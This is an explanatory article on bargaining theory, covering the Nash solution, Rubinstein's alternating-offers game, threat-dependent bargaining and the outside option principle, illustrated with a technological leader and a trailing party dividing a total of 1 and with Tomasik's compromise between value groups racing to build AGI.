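# Outside Options and Disagreement Payoffs in Alternating-Offers Bargaining

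## How two parties divide something, and the ways talks can fail

Bargaining theory is the part of economics and game theory that deals with parties who would all gain from an agreement but want different ones, such as a union and an employer negotiating a wage, or two states negotiating over trade. Most of the theory concerns two rational parties who each know what the other wants. The aim is to work out how much each will get, and how far this depends on what each could get without a deal.

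Suppose that two parties are dividing a total of 1, and that one of them, the leader, has a technological lead over the other, the trailing party. Value is linear in shares, meaning that each further hundredth is worth as much to its owner as the one before. If the leader broke off the talks and seized what it could, it would end up with 0.6, the trailing party would keep 0.1, and the struggle would waste the remaining 0.3. A peaceful division saves the 0.3, so both parties can do better with a deal than without one. Standard models of rational bargaining give two different answers for what that deal would be. In one, the leader gets 0.75 and the trailing party gets 0.25. In the other, the leader gets 0.6, the same amount it could have seized, and the trailing party gets 0.4.

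The leader in this example has a decisive advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough that its holder could take most of what is in dispute without the others' consent. The term is short for "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead that would allow its holder to achieve complete world domination. The leader's advantage here is weaker, since it cannot take everything and destroys a good deal in the attempt.

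### The Nash solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) describes a bargaining situation by the set of possible deals and what the parties get if they do not cooperate. Each deal is a pair of payoffs, one for each party. The payoffs without cooperation are another such pair, which economists now call the disagreement point. At that point, the leader's payoff is d1 and the trailing party's is d2. A party's gain from a deal is its payoff from the deal minus its payoff at the disagreement point, and the Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains.

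Suppose a modeller takes the results of a seizure as the disagreement point, so that d1 = 0.6 and d2 = 0.1. A deal that gives the leader x gives the trailing party 1 − x, and the gains are x − 0.6 and 0.9 − x. At x = 0.7 the product is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. At x = 0.8 it is 0.02 again. At x = 0.75 both gains are 0.15 and the product reaches its maximum, 0.0225. The same thing happens with other numbers, because the two gains always add up to 1 − d1 − d2, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Each party therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the gain from agreement. For the leader that comes to

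leader's share = (1 + d1 − d2) / 2

Nash proved that only the product rule meets a set of conditions that a reasonable prediction ought to meet. His proof does not assume that negotiators actually multiply their gains. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II, module 1, Lecture 9*, states four conditions. The parties do not settle on a deal if another deal would be better for both (efficiency). If the set of deals and the disagreement point treat the two parties alike, they get equal payoffs (symmetry, which Nash read as equal skill at bargaining). Measuring one party's payoff on a different scale does not change the deal. Removing deals the parties would not have chosen also does not change the deal, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

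The proof starts with each party's payoffs scaled so that disagreement is worth 0 and the deal with the largest product is worth 1. No deal's payoffs can then add up to more than 2. If a deal's payoffs did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the (1, 1) deal would give expected payoffs whose product exceeds 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product. So the set of deals fits inside a larger, symmetrical set with (1, 1) on its edge. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) from the larger set. The smaller set also contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition the parties choose it there too.

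Nash's solution gives both parties equal gains only in the linear case, where each values an extra unit of money the same however much he already has. Nash's first example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine goods between them and have no money. At the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, and the product of their gains, 60, is larger than for any other swap. These gains can't be compared with each other, because each man's scale is arbitrary. If the two could also settle up in money, and both valued it linearly, Nash's solution would give them the same profit.

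In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent, which excludes a leader that can seize 0.6 and leave the other with 0.1. Three years later, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that each party in his model first binds itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. They add that the conclusions are meaningful only if the threats are real commitments.

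### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's formula doesn't include offers, refusals or the passage of time. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published an analysis of the alternating-offers game, which includes all three and has no last round. Most later work on outside options starts from this game. Ingolf Ståhl had studied the same procedure from 1967 on, chiefly in versions with a last round or some other point at which one side must give way.

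Play goes as follows. The leader proposes a division. If the trailing party accepts, the game ends there and both take their shares. If it refuses, one round passes and the trailing party makes a proposal of its own, which the leader accepts or refuses. The right to propose goes on changing hands until somebody accepts. Nothing binds a party to an offer it made earlier, and if nobody ever accepts, both get nothing. (The leader cannot seize anything yet. The game in its plain form has no exit.)

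Both parties lose by waiting. A share that arrives one round later keeps only a fraction δ of its value, and economists call δ the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, half of the total is worth 0.45 if the parties agree after one refusal and 0.405 if they agree after two. This loss makes the game solvable. John Cross, an economist whom Binmore and colleagues quote, remarked in 1969 that if the parties did not care when they agreed, they would not care whether they agreed.

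The right to make a counteroffer matters just as much, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) show in *Modeling Bargaining* by starting with simpler games. If the leader makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it keeps everything, because the trailing party can only accept the offer or get nothing. If the leader makes every offer over endless rounds, it still keeps everything, even if it is the more impatient of the two.

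If the other party can make one counteroffer, it makes the final offer in the second round and takes the whole total, which is worth 0.9 to it today. The first proposer therefore has to offer it 0.9 at the start and keeps 0.1. With three rounds, the first proposer also makes the final offer, and its opening share is 0.91. With four rounds, it is 0.181. In general, the first proposer keeps 1 − δx, where x is the first proposer's share in a game one round shorter. Its share rises and falls depending on which party makes the final offer, but the swings shrink as rounds are added. With fifty rounds, its share is within 0.003 of the 0.526 it would get in Rubinstein's endless game.

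Without a last round to reason back from, a modeller needs another way to rule out bluffs. Suppose the leader announces that it will never take less than 0.9. If the trailing party believes this, its best reply is to accept 0.1, and as long as it does, the leader has no reason to change its demand. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium because each is a best reply to the other. The same reasoning supports a demand of 0.8, 0.3, or any other share, so Nash equilibrium alone does not rule out any division.

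But suppose the trailing party ignores the announcement and offers the leader 0.85. Even if the leader could get its full 0.9 by waiting one more round, that would be worth only 0.81 today. It does better to accept, so its announcement was not credible. Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such announcements. It requires that every threat and promise would be in the party's interest to carry out when the time came, at every point the game could reach, including those it never does reach. Binmore and colleagues justify the requirement with Thomas Schelling's observation that parties find it very hard to commit themselves to a final position. They do not claim that commitment is impossible, and where a party can commit itself, they expect the commitment to matter more than anything else in the game.

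The solution itself takes a few lines of algebra. Every round in which the leader proposes has the same future ahead of it as every other such round, and likewise for the trailing party. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II, module 1, Lecture 8*, therefore looks for an equilibrium in which each party always makes the same proposal and always accepts the same minimum. Let x be the leader's share when the leader proposes, and y the leader's share when the trailing party proposes. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other party's minimum, and that minimum is what the other party could get by refusing and waiting one round. This gives two conditions of indifference:

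1 − x = δ(1 − y)

y = δx

By the first condition the trailing party does equally well whether it accepts 1 − x now or refuses, proposes in its turn and gets 1 − y a round later. By the second the leader does equally well whether it accepts y now or waits a round for x. Put δx in place of y in the first condition and it becomes 1 − x = δ − δ²x, so that x(1 − δ²) = 1 − δ. Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), the shares are

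first proposer: x = 1/(1 + δ)

other party: 1 − x = δ/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, the leader proposes about 0.526 for itself and 0.474 for the trailing party, which accepts at once. If the trailing party refused, it would claim 0.526 in the next round, but that is worth only 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 now, so it gains nothing by refusing. The leader would do worse by asking for more than 0.526, because the trailing party would refuse and propose 0.474 for the leader a round later, which is worth only 0.426 now. The value lost through delay determines the whole division, even though the parties agree without delay in equilibrium.

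This shows that the strategies are an equilibrium, but not that they are the only one. Binmore and colleagues give a proof of uniqueness by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that also works for many variants of the game. When the discount factors are equal, the proof starts by letting M be the most, and m the least, that a first proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

- A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later and can then get at most M, which is worth δM now. It will accept anything above δM, so a first proposer never has to settle for less than 1 − δM. Hence m ≥ 1 − δM.
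- The same party can also be sure of at least δm if it refuses, so the first proposer never gets more than 1 − δm. Hence M ≤ 1 − δm.

Together, the two bounds imply that M is at most 1/(1 + δ) and m is at least 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, the most and the least both equal 1/(1 + δ), so only one division is possible.

The first proposer's advantage, 0.526 against 0.474, is a somewhat arbitrary reward for speaking first, and it shrinks as the rounds get shorter. Suppose a year's delay reduces the value to each party by a tenth. If the parties exchange one offer a year, δ is 0.9 and the first proposer gets 0.526. With monthly offers, δ is the twelfth root of 0.9, about 0.991, and the first proposer gets 0.502. With daily offers, it gets 0.5001. As δ approaches 1, both shares, 1/(1 + δ) and δ/(1 + δ), approach one half. Short rounds are also the more believable assumption, because a party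 that has just refused an offer has no reason to wait long before making its own.

Equal shares depend on equal patience. If the leader has discount factor δ1 and the trailing party δ2, the same two conditions give the leader (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2) when it proposes first. As the rounds get shorter, the parties' shares approach inverse proportion to the rates at which their payoffs lose value over time. A leader whose payoff decays half as fast as the trailing party's gets two thirds. It gets more only because the more patient party loses less by refusing, not because of force.

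Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on several assumptions. If each party loses a fixed amount per round of delay, instead of a fraction of its share, and the first proposer loses less, the first proposer gets the whole total, however small the difference. If the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues judge that people usually perceive money more finely than delay, in which case this problem does not arise. If three parties must all agree, any division can be an equilibrium once δ is at least one half. An equal split is therefore a safe starting point when there are two parties, their losses from delay are proportional to their shares, and the total is finely divisible.

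### Three ways for talks to fail

Binmore and colleagues regard the formula and the game as complements. The formula is simple enough to apply to a wage or a treaty, and the game, which specifies who may do what and when, helps a modeller decide what to put into the formula. The two agree in the simplest case, where neither party receives anything until they reach a deal. Then d1 and d2 are both 0, and the formula gives the leader (1 + 0 − 0)/2 = 0.5. In Rubinstein's game with equally patient parties, the leader's share approaches the same value as the rounds get shorter. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved a more general version of this agreement in 1986.

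Cases in which the parties get something even without a deal are harder. Nash's disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they receive if they fail to agree, and Binmore and colleagues point out that talks can fail in three ways.

A party may decide that the talks are no longer worth its time and leave for good. Its outside option is the best payoff it can then get elsewhere. In Osborne's example, a buyer can walk out and approach another seller.

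An outside event may end the talks against both parties' wishes. In another of Osborne's examples, two inventors are negotiating how to split the proceeds of an invention, and a rival may publish before they agree. The breakdown payoffs are what each inventor would be left with if that happened. The inventors do not choose when the talks break down and can prevent it only by agreeing sooner.

Talks can also go on forever, if the parties keep refusing each other's offers, neither walks out, and no outside event ends them. The relevant payoff is then what each party receives while the disagreement lasts, called its impasse payoff or, by some authors, its inside option. In a strike, this is what the workers live on and what the firm still earns with the plant closed. In Rubinstein's basic game, it is zero for both parties, since neither gets anything until they agree.

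The three payoffs can differ widely for the same party. A striking worker may have little to live on during the strike, a good job waiting at another firm, and something in between if the employer goes bankrupt before they reach a deal. Nash's formula takes only one pair of disagreement payoffs and does not specify which pair to use. Binmore and colleagues report that economists who model wage negotiations commonly use the payoffs from leaving and ignore timing. Osborne tells his students to use the breakdown payoffs rather than those from leaving.

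For the leader and the trailing party the choice looks like this:

| How the talks fail | Name of the payoff | What it could mean for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| The leader ends them | Outside option | It decides to seize what it can and gets 0.6 |
| An event that neither chose ends them | Breakdown payoff | A clash that nobody ordered sets off the same struggle, and it gets 0.6 |
| They go on without agreement | Impasse payoff | It gets whatever its lead brings in while both sides keep talking, perhaps nothing |

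In the example, the leader could break off the talks and seize 0.6, which points to the top row. But the same 0.6 and 0.1 could describe a war that starts by accident, and if the leader's technology already brings it a growing part of the total while the talks drag on, some of its advantage belongs in the bottom row. If a modeller puts 0.6 and 0.1 into the formula, the leader gets 0.75. If the modeller instead uses an impasse in which both get nothing, the formula gives the leader 0.5. That is less than the leader could seize, so the trailing party has to raise its offer to 0.6 to keep the leader in the talks.

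## The first view: the advantage sets the starting point for the split

If a modeller treats the seizure as the starting point that a deal improves on, the leader's share is 0.75. Economists call this prediction split-the-difference because each party gets its no-deal payoff plus half of the gain from agreement. The gain here is the 0.3 that a fight would waste.

The argument for this view starts from what each party would have without a deal, which is 0.6 for the leader and 0.1 for the trailing party. Neither will accept less than that, and they can get the remaining 0.3 only if both agree. However unequal they are otherwise, they are in the same position with regard to the 0.3, so it is hard to see why one should get more of it than the other. If the split were 0.6 to 0.4, the whole gain would go to the trailing party. The leader would be no better off for keeping the peace, even though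 peace depends on its consent as much as on the other's.

A weaker or stronger lead changes the shares as follows, with the leader's figure first:

| The lead | No-deal payoffs | Gain from agreement | Shares in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| As in the main example | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Strong | 0.9 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

The weak lead is the most surprising of these cases. A leader that could seize only 0.4 would do better with an equal split, so it would never attack a trailing party that offered it half. Yet this view gives the leader 0.15 more than half because of its strength. Any increase in the amount the leader could seize raises its share by half as much, even if it would never use that strength.

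The trailing party's no-deal payoff matters just as much as the leader's. If a seizure would leave the trailing party with nothing instead of 0.1, its share in the deal falls from 0.25 to 0.2, even though the leader could take no more than before. The amount a fight would waste doesn't affect the split if the difference between the no-deal payoffs stays the same. With no-deal payoffs of 0.5 and 0, a fight would waste 0.5 instead of 0.3, but the leader still gets 0.75 because the difference is still 0.5.

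### Wages and compromises between value systems

The older wage models that Binmore and colleagues describe use the payoffs from leaving as the disagreement point. Suppose a worker adds 100 a day to a firm's income and could earn 60 elsewhere, while the firm would get nothing from the job if she left. Split-the-difference predicts a wage of 80. If the other job paid only 40, it predicts 70, even though she has no intention of taking the other job in either case.

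Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the same reasoning to groups with different values that are competing to control the future. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if it means losing most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on everything that follows. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0. If they are equally likely to win, each can expect 50 from continuing the race, so Tomasik takes (50, 50) as the disagreement point.

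A deal can give both sides more than 50 because their values are not exact opposites. The ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that this deal might be worth 60 to each side.

He also works out a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so the no-deal payoffs are 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. The possible deals lie on a curve where the ecologists get 100 − A²/100 if the welfarists get A. In his table, the product of gains is largest when the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. With equal chances of winning, the same curve would give the ecologists about 63 and the welfarists about 61, so the stronger position raises the ecologists' payoff by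 about 25 points.

The ecologists gain only 8 over their no-deal payoff, while the welfarists gain 14. The gains differ because each point the ecologists give up at that part of the curve gives the welfarists about a point and a half.

Tomasik's payoffs without a deal always add up to 100, because he assumes that the race destroys nothing. Any gain from agreement therefore has to come from how each party's value changes with its share of the resources. If two groups want completely different things and are indifferent to risk, they gain nothing by agreeing, because a certain two thirds of the resources is worth no more to them than a two-thirds chance of everything. If a group's value rises with the square of its resources, it prefers the gamble, because an even chance of everything is worth twice as much to it as a certain half. The leader and the trailing party value shares linearly, so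 their gain of 0.3 comes entirely from avoiding a destructive fight.

The split depends on what each party can contribute to a deal as well as on its chance of winning. In another of Tomasik's examples, a group that wants paperclips has twice the power of a group that wants staples, so the expected division is two thirds to one third. He then supposes that the staple group can design staples with paperclips inside them, which it would not bother to do without a deal. If each unit of resources spent on these staples also yields half a unit's worth of paperclips, Nash's solution gives the staple group half of the resources instead of a third, even though its chance of winning has not changed. The paperclip group gets three quarters of the value it would get from controlling all the resources, instead of two thirds.

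Tomasik accepts that deals reached this way will not be fair in the ordinary sense, because those with more power get more of what they want. He comments that "might makes right". A farmer who supports slavery would get a compromise that is more than 99% against it, because the other side is so much stronger. Tomasik also advises a small group that expects to grow not to settle too early, just as a company's founders may hold out for a better price.

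His choice of disagreement point is easy to defend in a race that is already under way, because without an agreement the race continues and nobody has to decide to start it. The two views differ mainly on whether a leader's 0.6 can also be the disagreement point when the leader would have to break off talks and attack.

Where there is no race, a modeller needs another starting point. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents too far apart in the universe to ever communicate. Each regards its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so all of them may do better if each promotes a mixture of everyone's values. They hold no talks that could fail, but a bargaining model still needs a disagreement point. Treutlein's natural candidate is the equilibrium in which each agent does what is best by its own values, given what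 the others do. In his model, that means ignoring everyone else's values.

Treutlein doubts that the equilibrium payoffs are always the right disagreement point, because using them can make stable agreement impossible when there are more than two parties. In one of his examples, the equilibrium gives three parties 5, 5 and 15. The first two could get 8 each by cooperating with each other, but the third would then get at most 5. No feasible deal gives the third party 15 and the first two enough to keep them from making a separate deal. He therefore discusses other disagreement points, including one from Nash's 1953 paper that depends on what the parties threaten to do.

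### Nash's theory of variable threats

So far, the no-deal payoffs have been fixed. In Nash's 1953 theory, they depend on the parties' threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarize the theory as a two-stage game in which the parties first choose their threats independently, then get the Nash solution measured from the disagreement point those threats produce.

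Nash derived the second stage from a simple game of demands. Knowing both threats, each party says how much it wants. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise both carry out their threats. Any two demands that add up to the total are in equilibrium, provided neither party would prefer that the threats be carried out. To choose among these equilibria, Nash supposed that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. As *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) points out, he gave no explicit formula for this uncertainty and looked at what happens as it becomes small.

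In the linear case, the parties divide the gain equally. A party that raises its demand by a hundredth gets that hundredth if the demands still fit, but it also increases the risk that they do not, in which case it loses its whole gain over the disagreement payoff. It stops raising its demand when these two effects balance. Both parties face the same chance that the demands fit, and an extra hundredth adds the same risk whichever of them asks for it, so the effects can balance for both only if they have the same gain to lose.

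With the second stage settled, each party can work out which threat will serve it best. The leader's share is (1 + d1 − d2)/2, so the leader wants the difference d1 − d2 to be as large as possible, and the trailing party wants it to be as small as possible. Suppose that if the talks fail, the leader can either seize what it can or hold back, and the trailing party can either yield or resist. The four combinations are as follows:

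| Threats | No-deal payoffs | Difference | Shares in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize, yield | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Seize, resist | 0.4 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| Hold, yield | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Hold, resist | 0.2 and 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

The leader does better by threatening to seize, whatever the trailing party threatens. This raises the difference between their disagreement payoffs from 0 to 0.5 if the trailing party yields, and from −0.1 to 0.4 if it resists. The trailing party does better by threatening to resist, which lowers the difference by 0.1 whether or not the leader threatens to seize. The disagreement point is therefore (0.4, 0). The parties split the 0.6 gain from agreement equally, so the final shares are 0.7 and 0.3.

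If the trailing party resisted, it would lose its last 0.1, but the leader would lose 0.2. Threatening to resist therefore raises the trailing party's share in the deal from 0.25 to 0.3. In general, a threat helps the party that makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other party more.

Because one party wants a large difference and the other a small one, their choice of threats is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Every such game with finitely many options has a definite value (here, 0.4) if the parties can choose among them at random. Nash's theory therefore always yields a single pair of shares, even if several pairs of threats are in equilibrium.

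Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, find that the main theories with variable threats, including those of Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, all give the same solution when two fully informed parties can transfer value without loss. Kalai and Kalai also give a short way to calculate it. Each party starts with half of the largest total that the two could produce together. The stronger party then adds half of the value of the difference game, and the other party subtracts the same amount. For the leader this gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

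*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) applies the method to a game in which the best joint action gives the first player 600 and the second 80. Half of the total is 340. The best threats would leave the players with 300 and 100, so half of the difference is 100. The first player therefore ends up with 340 + 100 = 440, and the second with 340 − 100 = 240. The first player has to hand over 160 of its 600 because it cannot get the 600 without the second player's cooperation.

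### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

The shares of 0.7 and 0.3 depend on the trailing party's threat to resist an attack, which it makes only to get a better deal and would not want to carry out. If the talks failed and the leader attacked, the trailing party would get 0.1 by yielding and nothing by resisting, so it would yield unless it had bound itself beforehand.

Diffractor's main objection to this approach, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, is that rewarding threats gives parties a reason to find new ways of hurting one another, even if they never intend to use them. Suppose one party acquires an option that wouldn't affect its own payoff but that the other would pay $1000 to avoid. The other party's disagreement payoff falls by $1000, and the owner of the option can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor adds that if talks sometimes failed, a party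 that had chosen such a threat would soon wish it had chosen something else.

Threats can even leave a party worse off than it would be without bargaining. In a two-player game from Treutlein, the ordinary equilibrium gives each player 3. The second player has an action that would reduce its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. With that action as the threat, the Nash solution gives the second player 4.75 and the first player 2.5, which is less than the first player gets in the ordinary equilibrium. If the ordinary equilibrium is the starting point instead, the Nash solution gives each player 4.

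Diffractor traces the problem to one of the solution's conditions, that having more options should never leave a party worse off. Treutlein lists a condition to the same effect among those in Nash's 1953 theory. The game of chicken shows why somemight reject this condition. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has never had a steering wheel, its driver can only go straight, so any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car does have a wheel, the opponent can insist that its driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves him worse off.

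The same distinction applies to the trailing party. A leader might make concessions to an opponent that cannot help resisting, for example because its defences fire automatically and nobody can switch them off. This does not mean the leader should make the same concessions to an opponent that could yield but chooses to threaten resistance. Treutlein goes further and thinks it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion at all. If so, the threat should not count as a starting point for dividing the gain.

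Defenders of Nash's theory can answer that parties can sometimes bind themselves. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a threatener that carries out part of its threat to show that it means the rest. It also describes a case in which being predictable is an advantage. If an advanced AI system could predict people perfectly but they could not predict it, only they could make commitments that the other side could verify. A reader commenting on Diffractor's post questions the steering-wheel example on similar grounds, arguing that an agent free to choose its whole policy in advance can choose to go straight if bargaining fails, so it can make the threat without physically removing an option.

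Abreu and Pearce offer a reply that doesn't require either party to bind itself to a threat. In their model, two equally impatient parties act and make demands in every round, and collect payoffs while they bargain. They can sign an enforceable contract at any time. If both are known to be rational, many divisions are possible in equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each party is a stubborn type that follows a fixed strategy, whether or not it is rational.

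A rational party can now pretend to be stubborn. It demands the share that Nash's theory of threats would give it, accepts nothing less, and carries out Nash's threat in every round until the other party concedes, because stopping would reveal that it had been pretending. Abreu and Pearce prove that a party can secure almost its full Nash share in this way, and that the equilibrium payoffs approach Nash's as the chance that a party really is stubborn approaches zero. Greedier demands do not help, because a party that asks for more than half of the gain leaves its opponent with little to lose by holding out.

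This is a serious answer to the charge that the threats are empty, since a party can have good reason to act against its immediate interest when its reputation is at stake. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, a later article by Abreu and Pearce, concludes that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such repeated games than in Nash's original one. But the result fits threats that can be repeated better than those carried out only once. Two countries negotiating over trade can keep up a tariff round after round, whereas a single seizure that settles the matter gives the leader no comparable way to build a reputation during the talks.

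Diffractor's own proposal keeps the equal division of the gain but changes the point from which the parties measure it. The fallback would have to be an equilibrium, so that each party would be doing what was best for it if the talks failed. He prefers a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties may coordinate through a shared random signal and neither gains by departing from the action the signal assigns to it.

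In the example with the leader, this remedy helps the stronger party. Seizing is better for the leader whatever the trailing party does, and once the leader seizes, yielding is better for the trailing party. The only equilibrium is therefore (0.6, 0.1), and the shares return to 0.75 and 0.25. The trailing party loses the 0.05 it had gained by threatening to resist, a threat it would not have wanted to carry out. The leader loses nothing, because it would have wanted to carry out its threat anyway.

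Diffractor presents the proposal as unfinished and admits to two large problems. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and he has no principled way to choose a fair one. In chicken, for instance, the first driver swerves in one equilibrium and the second swerves in another, and the choice between them could decide most of what the parties are bargaining over. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what a group could get without a deal, because that depends on whether the others cooperate or fight among themselves.

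The commenter who defended threats adds that an equilibrium fallback would give parties another reason to change their own preferences before the talks begin, to move the equilibrium in their favour. The commenter suggests instead using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. That would base the starting point on facts instead of threats, but if the parties always reach agreement, nobody observes the conflict they avoided. The commenter tentatively proposes assuming that some talks will fail and learning from those, but a struggle over the whole long-term future may have no earlier failures to learn from.

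## The second view: the advantage only sets a minimum for the leader

The first view gives 0.65 to a leader that could seize only 0.4, even though it would never attack a trailing party that offered it half. On the second view, a threat the leader would not carry out does not increase its share, so this leader gets 0.5, the same as if it could seize nothing. A leader that could seize 0.6 would attack if offered only half, so the trailing party has to offer 0.6 but has no reason to offer more.

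Economists call this the outside option principle. An outside option changes the division only if it is worth more than the share its holder would get without it. Such an option is binding, and its holder gets exactly what the option is worth. The division that this principle predicts is called deal-me-out.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates the principle with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for anything above £50,000, Mohan will pay up to £70,000, and they are equally impatient, so they would normally agree on £60,000. If another buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer of £59,000, her threat to accept it isn't credible, because she can get £60,000 from Mohan, so the price stays at £60,000. If the offer is £65,000, she would accept it unless Mohan matched it, so he has to match it, but a penny more is enough to secure the sale. Splitting the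 difference between the other buyer's offer and Mohan's £70,000 limit would give £64,500 in the first case and £67,500 in the second.

The principle came out of research on wages. Shaked and Sutton (1984), in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied a firm that can switch between rival workers, with some friction. Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, explain why threatening to hire an unemployed worker instead gives the firm less power than one might expect. The current worker can answer that the firm would be in exactly the same position with her replacement, one period later.

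Sutton (1986), in *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, then used one party's outside option as his main example of what models with explicit offers could add to Nash's theory. Later authors usually credit the principle to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), who tested it in the laboratory in *An outside option experiment* and objected that economists had often "naively" put outside options into Nash's formula as disagreement payoffs.

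### Why the trailing party offers the option's value and no more

The proof adds one rule to Rubinstein's alternating-offers game. A party that has just refused an offer may now leave for good and take its outside option at once, or it may stay and make a counteroffer one round later. Binmore and colleagues think this captures the essence of face-to-face bargaining, because nobody can leave without first hearing an offer, and the other side therefore always has a last chance to save the talks. (Other rules about who may leave, and when, can give other results.)

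Let e be what the leader would get by leaving. Suppose for now that the trailing party has no outside option, that both parties have the discount factor δ, and that neither receives anything while the talks go on. As before, x is the leader's share when the leader proposes and y is the leader's share when the trailing party proposes.

The trailing party's position has not changed. If it refuses an offer, all it can do is wait a round and make its own proposal, so the first condition is still

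1 − x = δ(1 − y)

The leader now has two alternatives to accepting an offer. It can wait a round and get x, which is worth δx today, or it can leave and get e. It will choose whichever is better, and the trailing party has to match that:

y = the larger of e and δx

If waiting is better, both conditions are the same as in the game without an exit, and so are the shares: x = 1/(1 + δ) and y = δ/(1 + δ). Waiting is better as long as e is no more than δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.474 when δ is 0.9.

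A leader that could seize 0.4 falls into this case. It may threaten to attack unless it gets 0.65. But if the trailing party offers 0.474, the leader can accept the offer, attack for 0.4, or refuse and wait for 0.526, which is worth 0.474 today. The trailing party knows that attacking is the worst of these options, so it makes the same offer it would make to a leader that could not attack.

Now suppose that e is more than δ/(1 + δ). The leader would rather leave than wait, so the trailing party offers it exactly e. Putting e in place of y in the first condition gives the share of a leader that moves first:

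x = 1 − δ(1 − e)

If e is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, the leader proposes 0.64 for itself. The trailing party accepts the remaining 0.36 because refusing would get it 0.4 in the next round, which is worth only 0.36 today. The leader gets the extra 0.04 because it moves first. With monthly offers, when δ is about 0.991, the leader gets 0.6035, and with daily offers it gets 0.6001. As δ approaches 1, the leader's share approaches e. If the trailing party moves first, the leader gets exactly 0.6 however long the rounds are.

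Suppose that the leader demands 0.75 instead, as it should on the first view. The trailing party refuses, because 0.25 is less than the 0.36 it can get by waiting, and a round later it offers the leader 0.6. If the leader holds out for another round, it can get 0.64, but that is worth only 0.576 at the time of the offer. Attacking would give it 0.6, no more than the offer. So the leader accepts, and its higher demand has only delayed the agreement.

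The method used to prove uniqueness in Rubinstein's game also rules out any other equilibrium here. Let M and m again be the most and the least the leader can get when it proposes.

- If the leader refuses an offer, it can be sure of at least the larger of e and δm, and it can get at most the larger of e and δM. These figures limit what the trailing party can keep for itself when it proposes.
- When the leader proposes, the trailing party accepts anything better than the most it could get by waiting. Hence m ≥ 1 − δ(1 − the larger of e and δm).
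- The trailing party also refuses anything worse than the least it could get by waiting. Hence M ≤ 1 − δ(1 − the larger of e and δM).

Both bounds compare a share with the same expression. When the share rises, the expression rises by at most δ² times as much, which is less, so the two can be equal only at the x already found. M cannot be above x and m cannot be below it, so both equal x. *Bargaining and Markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) gives detailed proofs for this family of models.

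Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, gives a more intuitive reason why there is only one equilibrium. A party that intends to leave at some point would rather leave now than two rounds later, when the same option will be worth less. Whether it should leave now therefore depends only on whether the option is worth more than what it would get in a game without the option, and not on either party's guesses about later threats.

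### Two ways to use the same formula

The second view still uses the Nash solution. Binmore and Eguia describe the result for short rounds as a Nash solution in two steps. The first step removes every deal that pays a party less than its outside option. The second step chooses the remaining deal with the largest product of gains, measured from what the parties would get if they refused each other's offers forever. In the example, both would get nothing, so the product is x(1 − x).

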